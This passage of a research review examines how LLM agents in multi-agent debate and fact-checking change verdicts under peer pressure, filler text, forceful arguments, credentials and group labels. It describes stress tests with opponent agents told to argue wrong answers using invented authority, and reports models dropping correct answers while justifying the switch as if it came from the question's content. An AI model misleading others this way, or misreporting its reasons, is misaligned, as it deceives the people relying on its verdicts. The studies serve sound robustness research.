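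Minority Sentinel uses a small statistical classifier to estimate the probability that the minority is right. Its inputs are 22 features of the discussion, such as whether the lone agent kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how much each side endorsed the other's reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features, including ratings of each side's argument. The system overturns the vote only if the probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across datasets.

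| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

GPT-4o found more of the correct minorities but also overturned many correct majorities. Minority Sentinel did better by intervening much less often. Its reported gain is somewhat optimistic, because He, Qiao and colleagues chose each dataset's threshold using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With one threshold for all six datasets, the best gain was 1.08 points. Over a third of the correct reversals at the original thresholds came from a single dataset of science and mathematics exam questions.

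A fact-checker would have to retrain the classifier on disputed claims with known verdicts. Some features might carry over, such as whether a lone agent has introduced new evidence, but they could also mislead the classifier. In the New Zealand debate, for example, the negative debater's seemingly decisive new evidence was a misattributed quotation.

### Limiting which peers an agent reads

Another approach is to control what each agent reads, so that a wrong majority has less chance to spread its answer. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, propose a system called DEAR that makes this choice again after every round. It compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning by converting them to embeddings, and gives each pair of agents a similarity score e between 0 and 1. For agent i in a group of V agents, it then computes a tendency to consult each peer j and an overall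 uncertainty:

bᵢⱼ = eᵢⱼ / (Eᵢ + V)

uᵢ = V / (Eᵢ + V)

Eᵢ is the sum of the agent's similarity scores. If an agent in a group of three has similarity scores of 0.9 with one peer and 0.3 with the other, Eᵢ is 1.2, the agent's tendencies to consult them are 0.21 and 0.07, and its uncertainty is 0.71.

A small trained network takes these numbers for all the agents and determines, for each pair, whether one agent will receive the other's response in the next round. A second network adjusts the randomness of each agent's responses. Both networks learn by trial and error, with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct, while the language models stay unchanged.

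Wu and colleagues report that their method is more accurate and uses fewer tokens than other debate methods on mathematics and question answering. Reading fewer messages saves tokens by itself, and whose messages each agent reads also affects the debate in other ways.

The similarity scores don't measure whether an agent is right. If two agents answer "refuted" on the Nigerian claim and one answers "supported", the scores could be the same whether the lone agent had noticed the date or misread the evidence. The network also receives each agent's identity, so it could learn that one model is usually more reliable than the others. With three copies of the same model, it would have little basis for choosing which one to protect.

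## Verdicts changed by irrelevant or neutral text

A peer's message names a speaker, states a verdict, usually gives reasons, and makes the agent's prompt longer. Any of these could cause the agent to change its verdict. If an agent drops "supported" on the Nigerian claim just because the word "refuted" now appears in its prompt, choosing its peers more carefully won't solve the problem. To find the cause, an experimenter can replace the peer's message with text that gives the agent no reason to change its verdict.

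### Four controls

In an invented illustration, an agent has noticed the newer 52% figure and correctly judged the Nigerian claim supported. Before it answers again, it reads one of these:

| Control | What the agent reads | What a switch would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bare re-ask | "Check your verdict and answer again." | The verdict was unstable without any outside influence |
| Answer with no speaker | "The verdict is refuted." | A stated verdict can sway the agent without a peer or a reason |
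| Reasoning about another problem | An argument that Prius sales have passed 5 million | Reading an argument can unsettle the agent even if it concerns another claim |
| Neutral filler | "The session continues below," repeated to the length of a peer's message | Extra text alone can unsettle the agent |

None of these texts mentions 2008 or offers a new population figure. The useful result is the difference between two controls, or between a control and a real message. If agents drop as many correct verdicts after filler as after a peer's argument, the argument probably isn't why they drop them.

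The controls are imperfect. The Prius argument ends with its own verdict, which an agent could mistake for a verdict on the Nigeria claim, and a sentence repeated 20 times is unusual in a prompt.

### A wrong answer from nobody

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) compared simply asking a model the question again with showing it an answer attributed to no one. It tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets of questions about science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and logic. None of the datasets involved checking claims against evidence.

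Each model first chose an answer, then was shown that answer with some added text and asked to answer again. In the main test, the added text was six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, the one the model had rated most likely of the wrong options. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation can't explain the switches. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer when the lines were wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when the lines were right. The first two rows are baselines in which no answer was suggested.

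| Added text | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| "The answer is X," six times, no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Hedged remarks from named people | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| The same from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

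Attributing the answer to numbered people made it slightly less persuasive than presenting it without a source. Attributing it to an expert panel added 12.9 percentage points, far less than the 56.2-point difference between presenting the answer without a source and just re-asking the question. A test like BenchForm, where six scripted agents all give a wrong answer, would count all of these switches as conformity.

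The models were also about equally likely to follow an unattributed answer whether it was right or wrong. Such answers can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often they are right and how often the model was right to begin with.

Models may lose some correct answers because the added text disturbs them rather than persuades them. When the six unattributed lines gave the correct answer, models that had already chosen it still switched to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. The lines didn't contain the wrong answer, so they can't have persuaded the models of it. The six reminders also caused more losses than the single re-ask, though they aren't fully neutral because they keep prompting the model to reconsider. A fairer baseline for six added lines may therefore be a loss rate of 20% to 26%, which would still leave more than 40 percentage points attributable to the wrong answer itself.

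Other variations support this reading. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, such as "E" in a question with four options, models lost only 15.2% of their correct answers. Rewording each line made almost no difference. But when Hu and Qu hid the options and had two of the models answer in their own words, those models lost 75.4% of their correct answers. They lost about half when simply asked again, so the lines added only 26.5 points to the loss.

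Repetition didn't explain the effect either. In a test, the same two models lost 91.6% of their correct answers after reading one unattributed line and 74.7% after six identical lines. They lost 51.3% after hearing from one named speaker and 62.7% after six. A line that a system copies into a prompt without its author's name could therefore influence a model more than several peers would.

The switches would be hard to spot in a transcript. After dropping a correct answer, models gave the new, wrong answer an average probability of 92%. When Hu and Qu asked the models to justify the new answer, 95.0% of the explanations for switches after unattributed text were about the content of the question, and the models acknowledged having reconsidered in only 1.4%.

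Susceptibility ranged from 42.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 91.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Among the three Qwen models, it rose with size. All six models tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

### Irrelevant, or weak evidence?

It might be reasonable for a model to give some weight to an unattributed answer. People often include text in a prompt because it is useful, and the models had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly on their own.

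Before the models switched, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.06, a ratio of about 15 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the added lines should reverse that preference only if they were more than 15 times as likely to appear if the wrong answer were true as if the correct one were. Six copies of a line shouldn't count as six independent pieces of evidence. The models may have been overconfident, which would lower the threshold, but many switched even when they had given the correct answer a probability above 0.99.

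Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the repeated answer as evidence and weigh it by how credible it looks. In a test with two models, the bare answer made them lose 97.0% of their correct answers. Introducing it as a retrieved reference raised the loss to 98.9%, and introducing it as an unrelated random string lowered it to 52.0%. The label evidently mattered, but losing about half the correct answers to text labelled as unrelated in the prompt is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence.

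The answer is simpler for claim checking, because the verdict has to follow from the evidence provided. "The verdict is refuted" contains no information about Nigeria's population, so a change of verdict caused by that sentence is irrelevant persuasion, even if the sentence comes from a reliable system.

The distinction is less clear when the evidence itself contains a verdict. A search may return an article in which a professional fact-checker rates the claim false, and a careful reader would take that rating seriously. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) avoids this problem in its annotated evidence, which consists of fact-checkers' articles. GPT-4o-mini removes every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict, so the model being tested has to work from the facts in the article.

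### Reasoning about another problem

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested the third control. Ten agents, all copies of one model, answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In peer debate, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, confidence and shortened reasoning before each revision. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it saw agents' reasoning about unrelated problems from the same dataset.

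The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains difficult exam questions on subjects such as physics and accounting. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on 1,017 of the mathematics problems. The other combinations of model and question set used 100 questions each. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

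| Test and model | Single answer | Peer debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

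Unrelated reasoning did better than peer debate in five of the six rows, and self-correction did better than debate in all six. On mathematics, Qwen agents did much better after debate than with a single answer, but they gained even more by revising alone, so comparing debate only with a single answer would overstate its benefit. The differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance.

Comparing the last two columns shows how much unrelated reasoning lowered accuracy. For Ministral on mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 17.0 points and peer debate lowered it by 27.6, so well over half of the harm from debate could have come from having other agents' reasoning in the prompt, whatever it was about. For Qwen on the exam questions, unrelated reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points and debate by 6.0, so most of that drop came from what the peers said about the question.

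Debate also used the most tokens. The next table shows how often agents switched answers between debate rounds, and the average number of tokens each method used per question.

| Test and model | Correct answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Tokens: debate | Tokens: unrelated reasoning | Tokens: self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 18,240 | 13,410 | 5,396 |
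| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 23,816 | 21,272 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 17,809 | 15,363 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 17,401 | 14,067 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 28,631 | 21,729 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 18,723 | 15,500 | 7,009 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured harmful switches in the other two conditions. For Qwen on mathematics, the rate was almost the same in all three, at 6.9% in debate, 7.1% with unrelated reasoning and 6.2% in self-correction. A researcher who measured only the debate might have blamed those losses on the peers. The agents did agree more after debate, when an average of 83.5% of them shared the most common answer, compared with 71.4% after unrelated reasoning and 73.0% after self-correction.

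Extra text can also hurt results by making answers too long. In an earlier run on the exam questions, agents were limited to 350 tokens per response. In the last round of debate, 82.2% of Ministral's responses hit that limit before stating an answer, compared with 48.6% after unrelated reasoning and 30.3% in self-correction. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's disadvantage against self-correction from 26.3 points to 3.3. Counting missing verdicts as changed ones would have greatly overstated the agents' susceptibility.

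Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated reasoning may still have been useful. It was coherent work on similar problems, so an agent could have picked up a calculation method or a helpful way to lay out its answer. This could explain why Qwen did better on mathematics with it than with self-correction. Similarly, an argument about Prius sales that compares an old figure with a new one might remind an agent to check the dates on Nigeria's figures. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest random words or shuffled sentences as a stricter control.

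### Neutral filler

Filler text doesn't provide even that kind of help. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used filler in debates on 50 opinion questions from international surveys. These questions have no right answer, so a change of answer can't be harmful or corrective.

The filler test used two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, because their answer probabilities were available. At a given point in a debate, Qian prepared two versions of a model's prompt. One contained the peer's latest argument, and the other a neutral procedural sentence repeated to about the same length. The model then rated its own earlier statement of its position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The measure is the difference between the expected ratings:

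Δ = Σ k · p(k | argument) − Σ k · p(k | filler)

Here k is a rating and p(k) is the probability the model gives it. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and 6 a probability of 0.2 after filler, its expected rating is 6.8. If those probabilities are reversed after an argument, the expected rating is 6.2 and Δ is −0.6.

When both debaters leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the peer's argument. Inkling's ratings barely differed, at 6.97 and 6.84. After a peer had strongly agreed with Qwen, argument and filler had nearly the same effect. So Qwen was responding to the argument's content and not just its length.

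The test doesn't show what the filler did by itself, because there was no version of the prompt without it. But ratings after filler were close to the maximum, so it can't have lowered them much.

Qian's debaters rarely changed their chosen option. In two-member debates, which also included several GPT-5.6 models, they switched in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. This is far below the rates Hu and Qu found, but it doesn't prove that newer models resist irrelevant text. The debaters often agreed from the start, they were giving opinions, and nobody gave them a bare contrary answer. Their own earlier answers may also have made them less likely to switch. Qwen's probability for its chosen option was 45.9% when it was given only the question and 93.0% when the prompt included its first answer.

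### Discussions that drift from the question

In a long debate, agents can produce the distracting text themselves. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, call the resulting decline "problem drift". They measure it by scoring the group's answer after every round and taking the change from the round before:

FOCUSᵣ = M(ŷᵣ, y) − M(ŷᵣ₋₁, y)

M is the score, ŷᵣ is the answer after round r and y is the correct answer. A discussion has drifted if the changes in score from one round to the next add up to less than zero. For example, if a panel's successive verdicts on a claim are right, right, wrong and wrong, the changes are 0, −1 and 0, and the total is −1.

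This measure of drift tracks only whether the answer got worse, not whether the agents strayed from the question. A panel that discussed only the claim would still count as drifting if it changed from a right verdict to a wrong one.

Becker and colleagues had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, each with a different expert persona, discuss ten kinds of task for seven rounds. When the task was to write, paraphrase or translate a text, where small edits can slowly lower the score, 75% to 89% of discussions drifted at some point. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, which are closer to claim checking, 7% to 16% drifted. Depending on the task, 18.5% to 45.4% of the discussions that drifted later returned to their earlier score. Recovery was least common on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning.

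Longer discussion hurt more often than it helped. On the MMLU-Pro exam, answers to 97 of 1,119 questions were worse after seven rounds than after one, and answers to 45 were better.

To find out why discussions drifted, eight people examined excerpts from 170 of them and could choose several causes for each. They most often chose a lack of progress (60 excerpts), poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity, including overanalysis (43). They chose a category that combined going off topic with failing to follow instructions for 35, so irrelevant talk was a factor in at most about a fifth of the excerpts. It was more common for the agents to keep discussing an answer that they should have left alone.

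Becker and colleagues tried to reduce drift by either redoing the round where the answer got worse or adding an agent that advised the others on how to improve the discussion. When they used the answer key to decide when to step in, redoing the round cut the number of drifting discussions on MMLU-Pro from 49 to about 36 out of 373, and adding the advising agent cut it to about 40.

A fact-checker doesn't have the correct answers to compare against, so the researchers also used a language model to detect the drift. It caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of the cases it flagged were correct. Even so, redoing the flagged rounds reduced the accuracy lost over seven rounds from 4.65 points to 2.59. With the smaller Qwen2-7B, advice reduced the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08. In both cases, the panel would have done at least as well by stopping after the first round, and would have used much less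 computation.

### Irrelevant passages in claim checking

Few claim-checking experiments add irrelevant or neutral text. None of the closest ones both adds such text to a debate and compares the harmful switches with a re-ask baseline.

The Tribunal study by Pavlíček and colleagues comes close to measuring how irrelevant text changes verdicts. Its packets included passages written for other claims, and when only those passages were left, the procedures still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims. But every procedure used the same mixture of passages, so the results don't show how many verdicts the extra passages changed. The same packets could be used to test this directly by having a judge read the annotated passages alone and then with the others added.

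*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tests longer contexts and different positions for the relevant evidence within the prompt, and finds that accuracy is sensitive to how a model receives additional information. *CaliDist* (2026) adds sentences to test questions that endorse a wrong option, such as "My teacher tells me the answer is" followed by that option. One of its tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, which is much like comparing a claim with a single piece of evidence.

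*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites experiments on retrieval more generally, in which one irrelevant passage reduced accuracy by 30% in the worst case. Losses were larger for passages that were closer in meaning. This matters for fact-checking because the search is designed to find text that resembles the claim. For the Nigerian claim, it could easily return the urban share of Ghana or of a single Nigerian state.

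A system can also fail to change its verdict when it should. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that models often keep their verdict after the evidence for it is removed, probably because they rely partly on what they learned in training. A model that ignored its prompt would pass all four controls, so a test of irrelevant persuasion also needs cases where the verdict should change, such as VitaminC's pairs of old and new sentences.

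### Filtering messages and passages

If unnecessary text does harm, a system could remove it before the agents read it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Think More or Read More?*, tried this with messages in *Hear Both Sides*. After each round, a separate call to a language model selects the responses that disagree most with each other and with the majority. It returns only the numbers identifying those responses, so the agents receive them in their original wording. The agents also see the last majority answer and an uncertainty score for each response.

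The tests used four agents, two rounds and six benchmarks covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and logic, but not claim checking. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The confidence filter is an earlier method that keeps only the half of the responses that the model was most confident in.

| Model | Vote, no discussion | All messages | Confidence filter | Disagreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
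| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 71.1 |

The disagreement filter beat full discussion by 2.1 to 9.7 points and a vote by 1.1 to 6.0 points. These margins somewhat overstate its advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of the two rounds for each debating method, which isn't possible for a vote.

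Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3% on arithmetic with full discussion, 79.7% with the disagreement filter, and 73.0% when the filter kept similar answers instead. Most of the gain may therefore have come from something the two filters shared, such as showing agents the last vote or sending fewer messages, rather than from disagreement.

With four agents, the filter removed 6% to 32% of the messages in the tests where the team counted removals. The extra call still made debates 3% to 14% slower.

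For a fact-checker, the larger problem is that this filter selects for disagreement, not relevance. If two agents answer "refuted" on the Nigerian claim and one answers "supported" because of the newer figure, the filter would probably keep the third response, which is what we want. But it might also keep an irrelevant response about Ghana because it differed from the others.

The Tribunal's auditor is closer to a relevance filter, but such a filter can easily be too lax or too strict. The 9B auditor was too lax when it accepted the React 365 quotation, and the 27B auditor was too strict.

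## Verdicts changed by length, confidence, style and source

A relevance filter wouldn't stop every bad argument. For example, an agent on the panel checking the Nigerian claim might introduce itself as an expert on population statistics and write three confident paragraphs in favour of the 36% figure. The message would pass the filter because it is about the right claim and cites a real document. If another agent then changes its verdict because of the length, the confidence or the supposed expertise, that is irrelevant persuasion, because none of these shows which figure is current.

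When people judge each other's arguments, features such as length, confidence and credentials can be useful clues, since experts are right more often than others and a long argument may contain more reasons. These features are much less useful when every agent can read the same evidence and a language model can produce confidence and credentials for either side on request. The source of a passage is still relevant, because whether a figure comes from a census or a blog affects how well it supports the claim.

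### A forceful falsehood against a plain fact

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, measured how often a judge prefers a forceful wrong answer to a plainly stated correct one. They call this share the persuasion override rate:

POR = (1/N) × Σ oᵢ

N is the number of questions, and oᵢ is 1 if the judge picks the wrong answer and 0 otherwise. This rate treats a hesitant mistake the same as a confident one, so they also define a confidence-weighted version:

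CW-POR = Σ oᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

The judge's confidence, cᵢ, is its own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5 and then multiplied by the probability the model gives to the more likely of the two answers. That probability is always at least 0.5. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736.

Here are five invented judgements:

| Question | Judge's choice | Rating | Probability | Confidence |
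|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 5 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Correct | 4 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| 3 | Wrong | 4 | 0.92 | 0.736 |
| 4 | Correct | 3 | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| 5 | Wrong | 2 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

The judge was wrong on two questions out of five, so the POR is 40%. The CW-POR is 0.976/3.126, or 31%, because the judge's confidence was lower for its wrong choices than for its correct ones. If its confidence on question 5 had been as high as on question 1, the CW-POR would be 44% and the POR would still be 40%.

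Agarwal and Khanna used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a popular myth, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). They gave one agent the correct answer to explain neutrally and another a wrong answer to defend emotionally, without admitting any doubt. A judge then read both arguments in random order. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each of which played all three roles, and varied the word limit from 30 to 300.

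Judges sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. For most models, the CW-POR was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little detail for a judge to tell them apart, while long ones leave more room for rhetoric. But both answers always had the same word limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges favor a long answer over a short one.

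The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style either, because the forceful answer was always the false one. A judge that believed the myth about sharks would have chosen the false answer even if it had been stated plainly. It would help to add one condition with two plain answers and another with a forceful true answer against a plain false one. The judge also had no documents to consult, unlike a judge in claim checking.

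### More opponents, better opponents and longer arguments

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, varied these features one at a time. In their experiments, one agent makes the final decision after reading answers and short reasons from five peers. Some peers are opponents told to argue for a particular wrong answer, using invented authority if necessary. The others answer honestly.

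One of the tests, BBQ, was designed to detect social bias, but it is fairly close to claim checking because each question comes with a short passage. The passage answers some of the questions. For the rest, the correct answer is "unknown", much like a verdict of "not enough evidence". The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy in per cent on the questions about race and ethnicity. The opponents all ran on GPT-4o, and o4-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

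| Opponents, of five peers | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer unknown | o4-mini, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 82.6 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 71.7 | 23.7 | 27.8 |

Accuracy changed little when one or two peers opposed the agent, but fell sharply when a majority did. When all five peers were wrong, GPT-4o answered only about half the questions correctly, even though the passage it was given contained the answer.

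The prompt may partly explain these losses, however. It told the deciding agent to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its choice, so an agent that followed the majority was arguably following instructions. A prompt that required the answer to follow from the passage might have produced much smaller losses.

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of length with a single opponent and found that longer arguments lowered accuracy much more on some kinds of question than on others. When the opponent's argument grew from one sentence (about 58 words) to three paragraphs (about 253 words), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.4% to 81.2% on race questions with the answer in the passage, and from 81.4% to 71.9% on the corresponding gender questions. When the answer was unknown, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points, and on MMLU-Pro exam questions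 it fell by at most 1.7 points.

One example resembles the drift to neutral verdicts in DebateCV. The passage described a man who had just started counselling and a woman who was an experienced therapist and "was able to help". Several peers correctly answered, with brief reasons, that the woman provided the counselling. One opponent took five sentences to argue that the passage didn't contain enough information, and the deciding agent agreed, perhaps because a long list of doubts can look like careful reading.

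The longer arguments also had room for more invented facts, so the losses may not be due to length alone. In the test of opponents' ability, a deciding agent running on Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.0% on BBQ and 29.9% on MMLU-Pro against three opponents on the same model, but 69.7% and 22.6% against three on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The prompt didn't name the opponents' models, so the larger model must have written more convincing arguments. A well-constructed case for a wrong answer can mislead even a careful reader, so this drop isn't clearly due to irrelevant persuasion either.

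Finally, Ko and colleagues had three opponents stress their credentials, present their case as logic and data, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles harmed Qwen2.5-7B further. With Qwen2.5-14B, all three lowered accuracy by up to 7 points on BBQ questions whose answer was unknown, but had no effect when the answer was in the passage. This is the reverse of the result for length. The style results suggest that style matters most to a fact-checker when the evidence is incomplete, but they come from only two models of the same family.

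### Labels that identify the speaker

An argument can also be more or less persuasive depending on who seems to have made it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), twelve open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered questions about general knowledge, logic and line lengths. The researchers then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly on its own, this time after seven scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer without reasons. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels.

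The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled its peers as members of that group or another. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer.

| Groups | Peers in the model's own group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
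| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The colours were unrelated to reliability, yet they made models much less likely to follow the other group. The rise for the model's own family and the fall for humans, two of the smaller differences from the unlabelled peers, could be due to chance. The effects are weaker than in people. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% with people from the participant's own group and 8% with outsiders.

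Ignoring outsiders helped here only because the peers were always wrong. The same habit could make a model ignore a correction, as Soffer and colleagues found when they had one of the seven peers give the correct answer. In Asch's work, such an ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. On a panel with several Qwen agents and one GPT agent, naming the models could therefore make the Qwen agents less likely to adopt the GPT agent's answer if only the GPT agent took account of the date on the Nigerian figure.

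Credentials had a larger effect than group labels. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when the prompt described their peers as safety-aligned, and 6.2% when it described them as not safety-aligned. The prompt gave no evidence for either description. The labels changed how much weight models gave the same answer, as did the authorship labels that Batra and colleagues swapped.

Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. A panel could also leave out names and credentials, which takes no extra computation, but agents could not then give more weight to a model with a better record. A program that combines the verdicts could still weight them by each model's measured accuracy on past claims.

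### Do reasoning models persuade more or resist better?

They can do both, according to *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *When Debate Helps*. Seven models, some tested with their reasoning mode both on and off, tried to persuade each other in pairs. When the listener had first answered an exam question correctly, the persuader argued for a wrong answer.

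The persuasion rate rose by 21 points on average when the listening model received the persuader's "thinking" (the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer) along with its argument. Thinking that was hidden from the listener had no consistent effect. Turning on the listener's own reasoning mode lowered the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when the persuader's thinking was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible.

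Visible thinking raised the persuasion rate even when it made no sense. In one comparison, the rate was 46.3% without the thinking and 65.8% with it. Replacing the thinking with random tokens of the same length gave 61.6%, and replacing it with repetitions of the conclusion gave 70.9%. Another model's thinking about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, perhaps because it contradicted the argument. So listeners responded to content, but much of the benefit of showing the thinking seems to have come from its length.

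The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D, which may have affected the rates. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the two options, the rates changed but the pattern across models stayed the same. A prompt telling listeners to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims made them harder to mislead, though the researchers warn that it can suppress useful changes of mind.

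In Ko and colleagues' experiments, o4-mini resisted wrong majorities better than GPT-4o when the passage gave the answer. When the answer was unknown, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o against three opponents and only slightly better against four or five. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than reasoning, but it suggests that reasoning protects an agent best when there is a clear answer to find.

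Debates between reasoning models can still improve their answers. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 disagreed about questions of cause and effect, they were far more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one than the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 conceded more readily. Qwen3's answers generally sounded more convincing to a non-expert, even when they were wrong. Both models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

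A model can reason about the evidence and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models received a peer's message that conflicted with the evidence for their task. Some reasoned step by step and cited the correct evidence, but still adopted the peer's wrong conclusion. On the Nigerian claim, an agent might quote the newer 52% figure and still answer "refuted" because a peer had said so. Using a program to derive the verdict, as Tribunal does, could catch some of these errors.

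### When hearing both sides helps a judge

In most of these experiments, nobody rebuts the misleading argument. A debate with fixed sides always includes a debater assigned to rebut it, which might help a judge who starts with mistaken beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views.

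The participants judged whether claims from a set of 121 were true or false, first alone and then after three rounds with AI agents. In some sessions, two GPT-4o agents argued opposite sides. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants could question the agents, all of which had reference sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of participants' judgements that were correct.

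| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

For people with mainstream views, debate did better than an adviser only because it led fewer of them to abandon a correct answer. This happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser. With either method, they changed a wrong answer to a correct one in about 15.5% of sessions. Across both groups, only about half of the people who started with the correct answer kept it after the adviser argued against it.

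This comparison favours debate because one debater always defended the correct answer, whereas the adviser defended it only about half the time. Rahman and colleagues didn't test what participants would have done with the sources alone, or with a second look and no help. The sceptical participants also improved after debate, but their final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher than with an adviser, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that debate especially helps people with mistaken beliefs is therefore weak.

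After debates, language models judged claims about as accurately as people did. GPT-4o was correct on 69.8% of claims and Qwen2.5-7B on 70.7%. GPT-4o's accuracy was higher when its prompt gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, at 77.3% if the debaters didn't know about this persona and 78.5% if they did.

These results seem to contradict those from DebateCV, whose untrained judge did worse after reading a debate. But He and colleagues compared that judge with an agent that read the evidence directly, a much harder standard to beat than an adviser who is often wrong. Their judge could also shift to neutral verdicts, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges had to choose between true and false.

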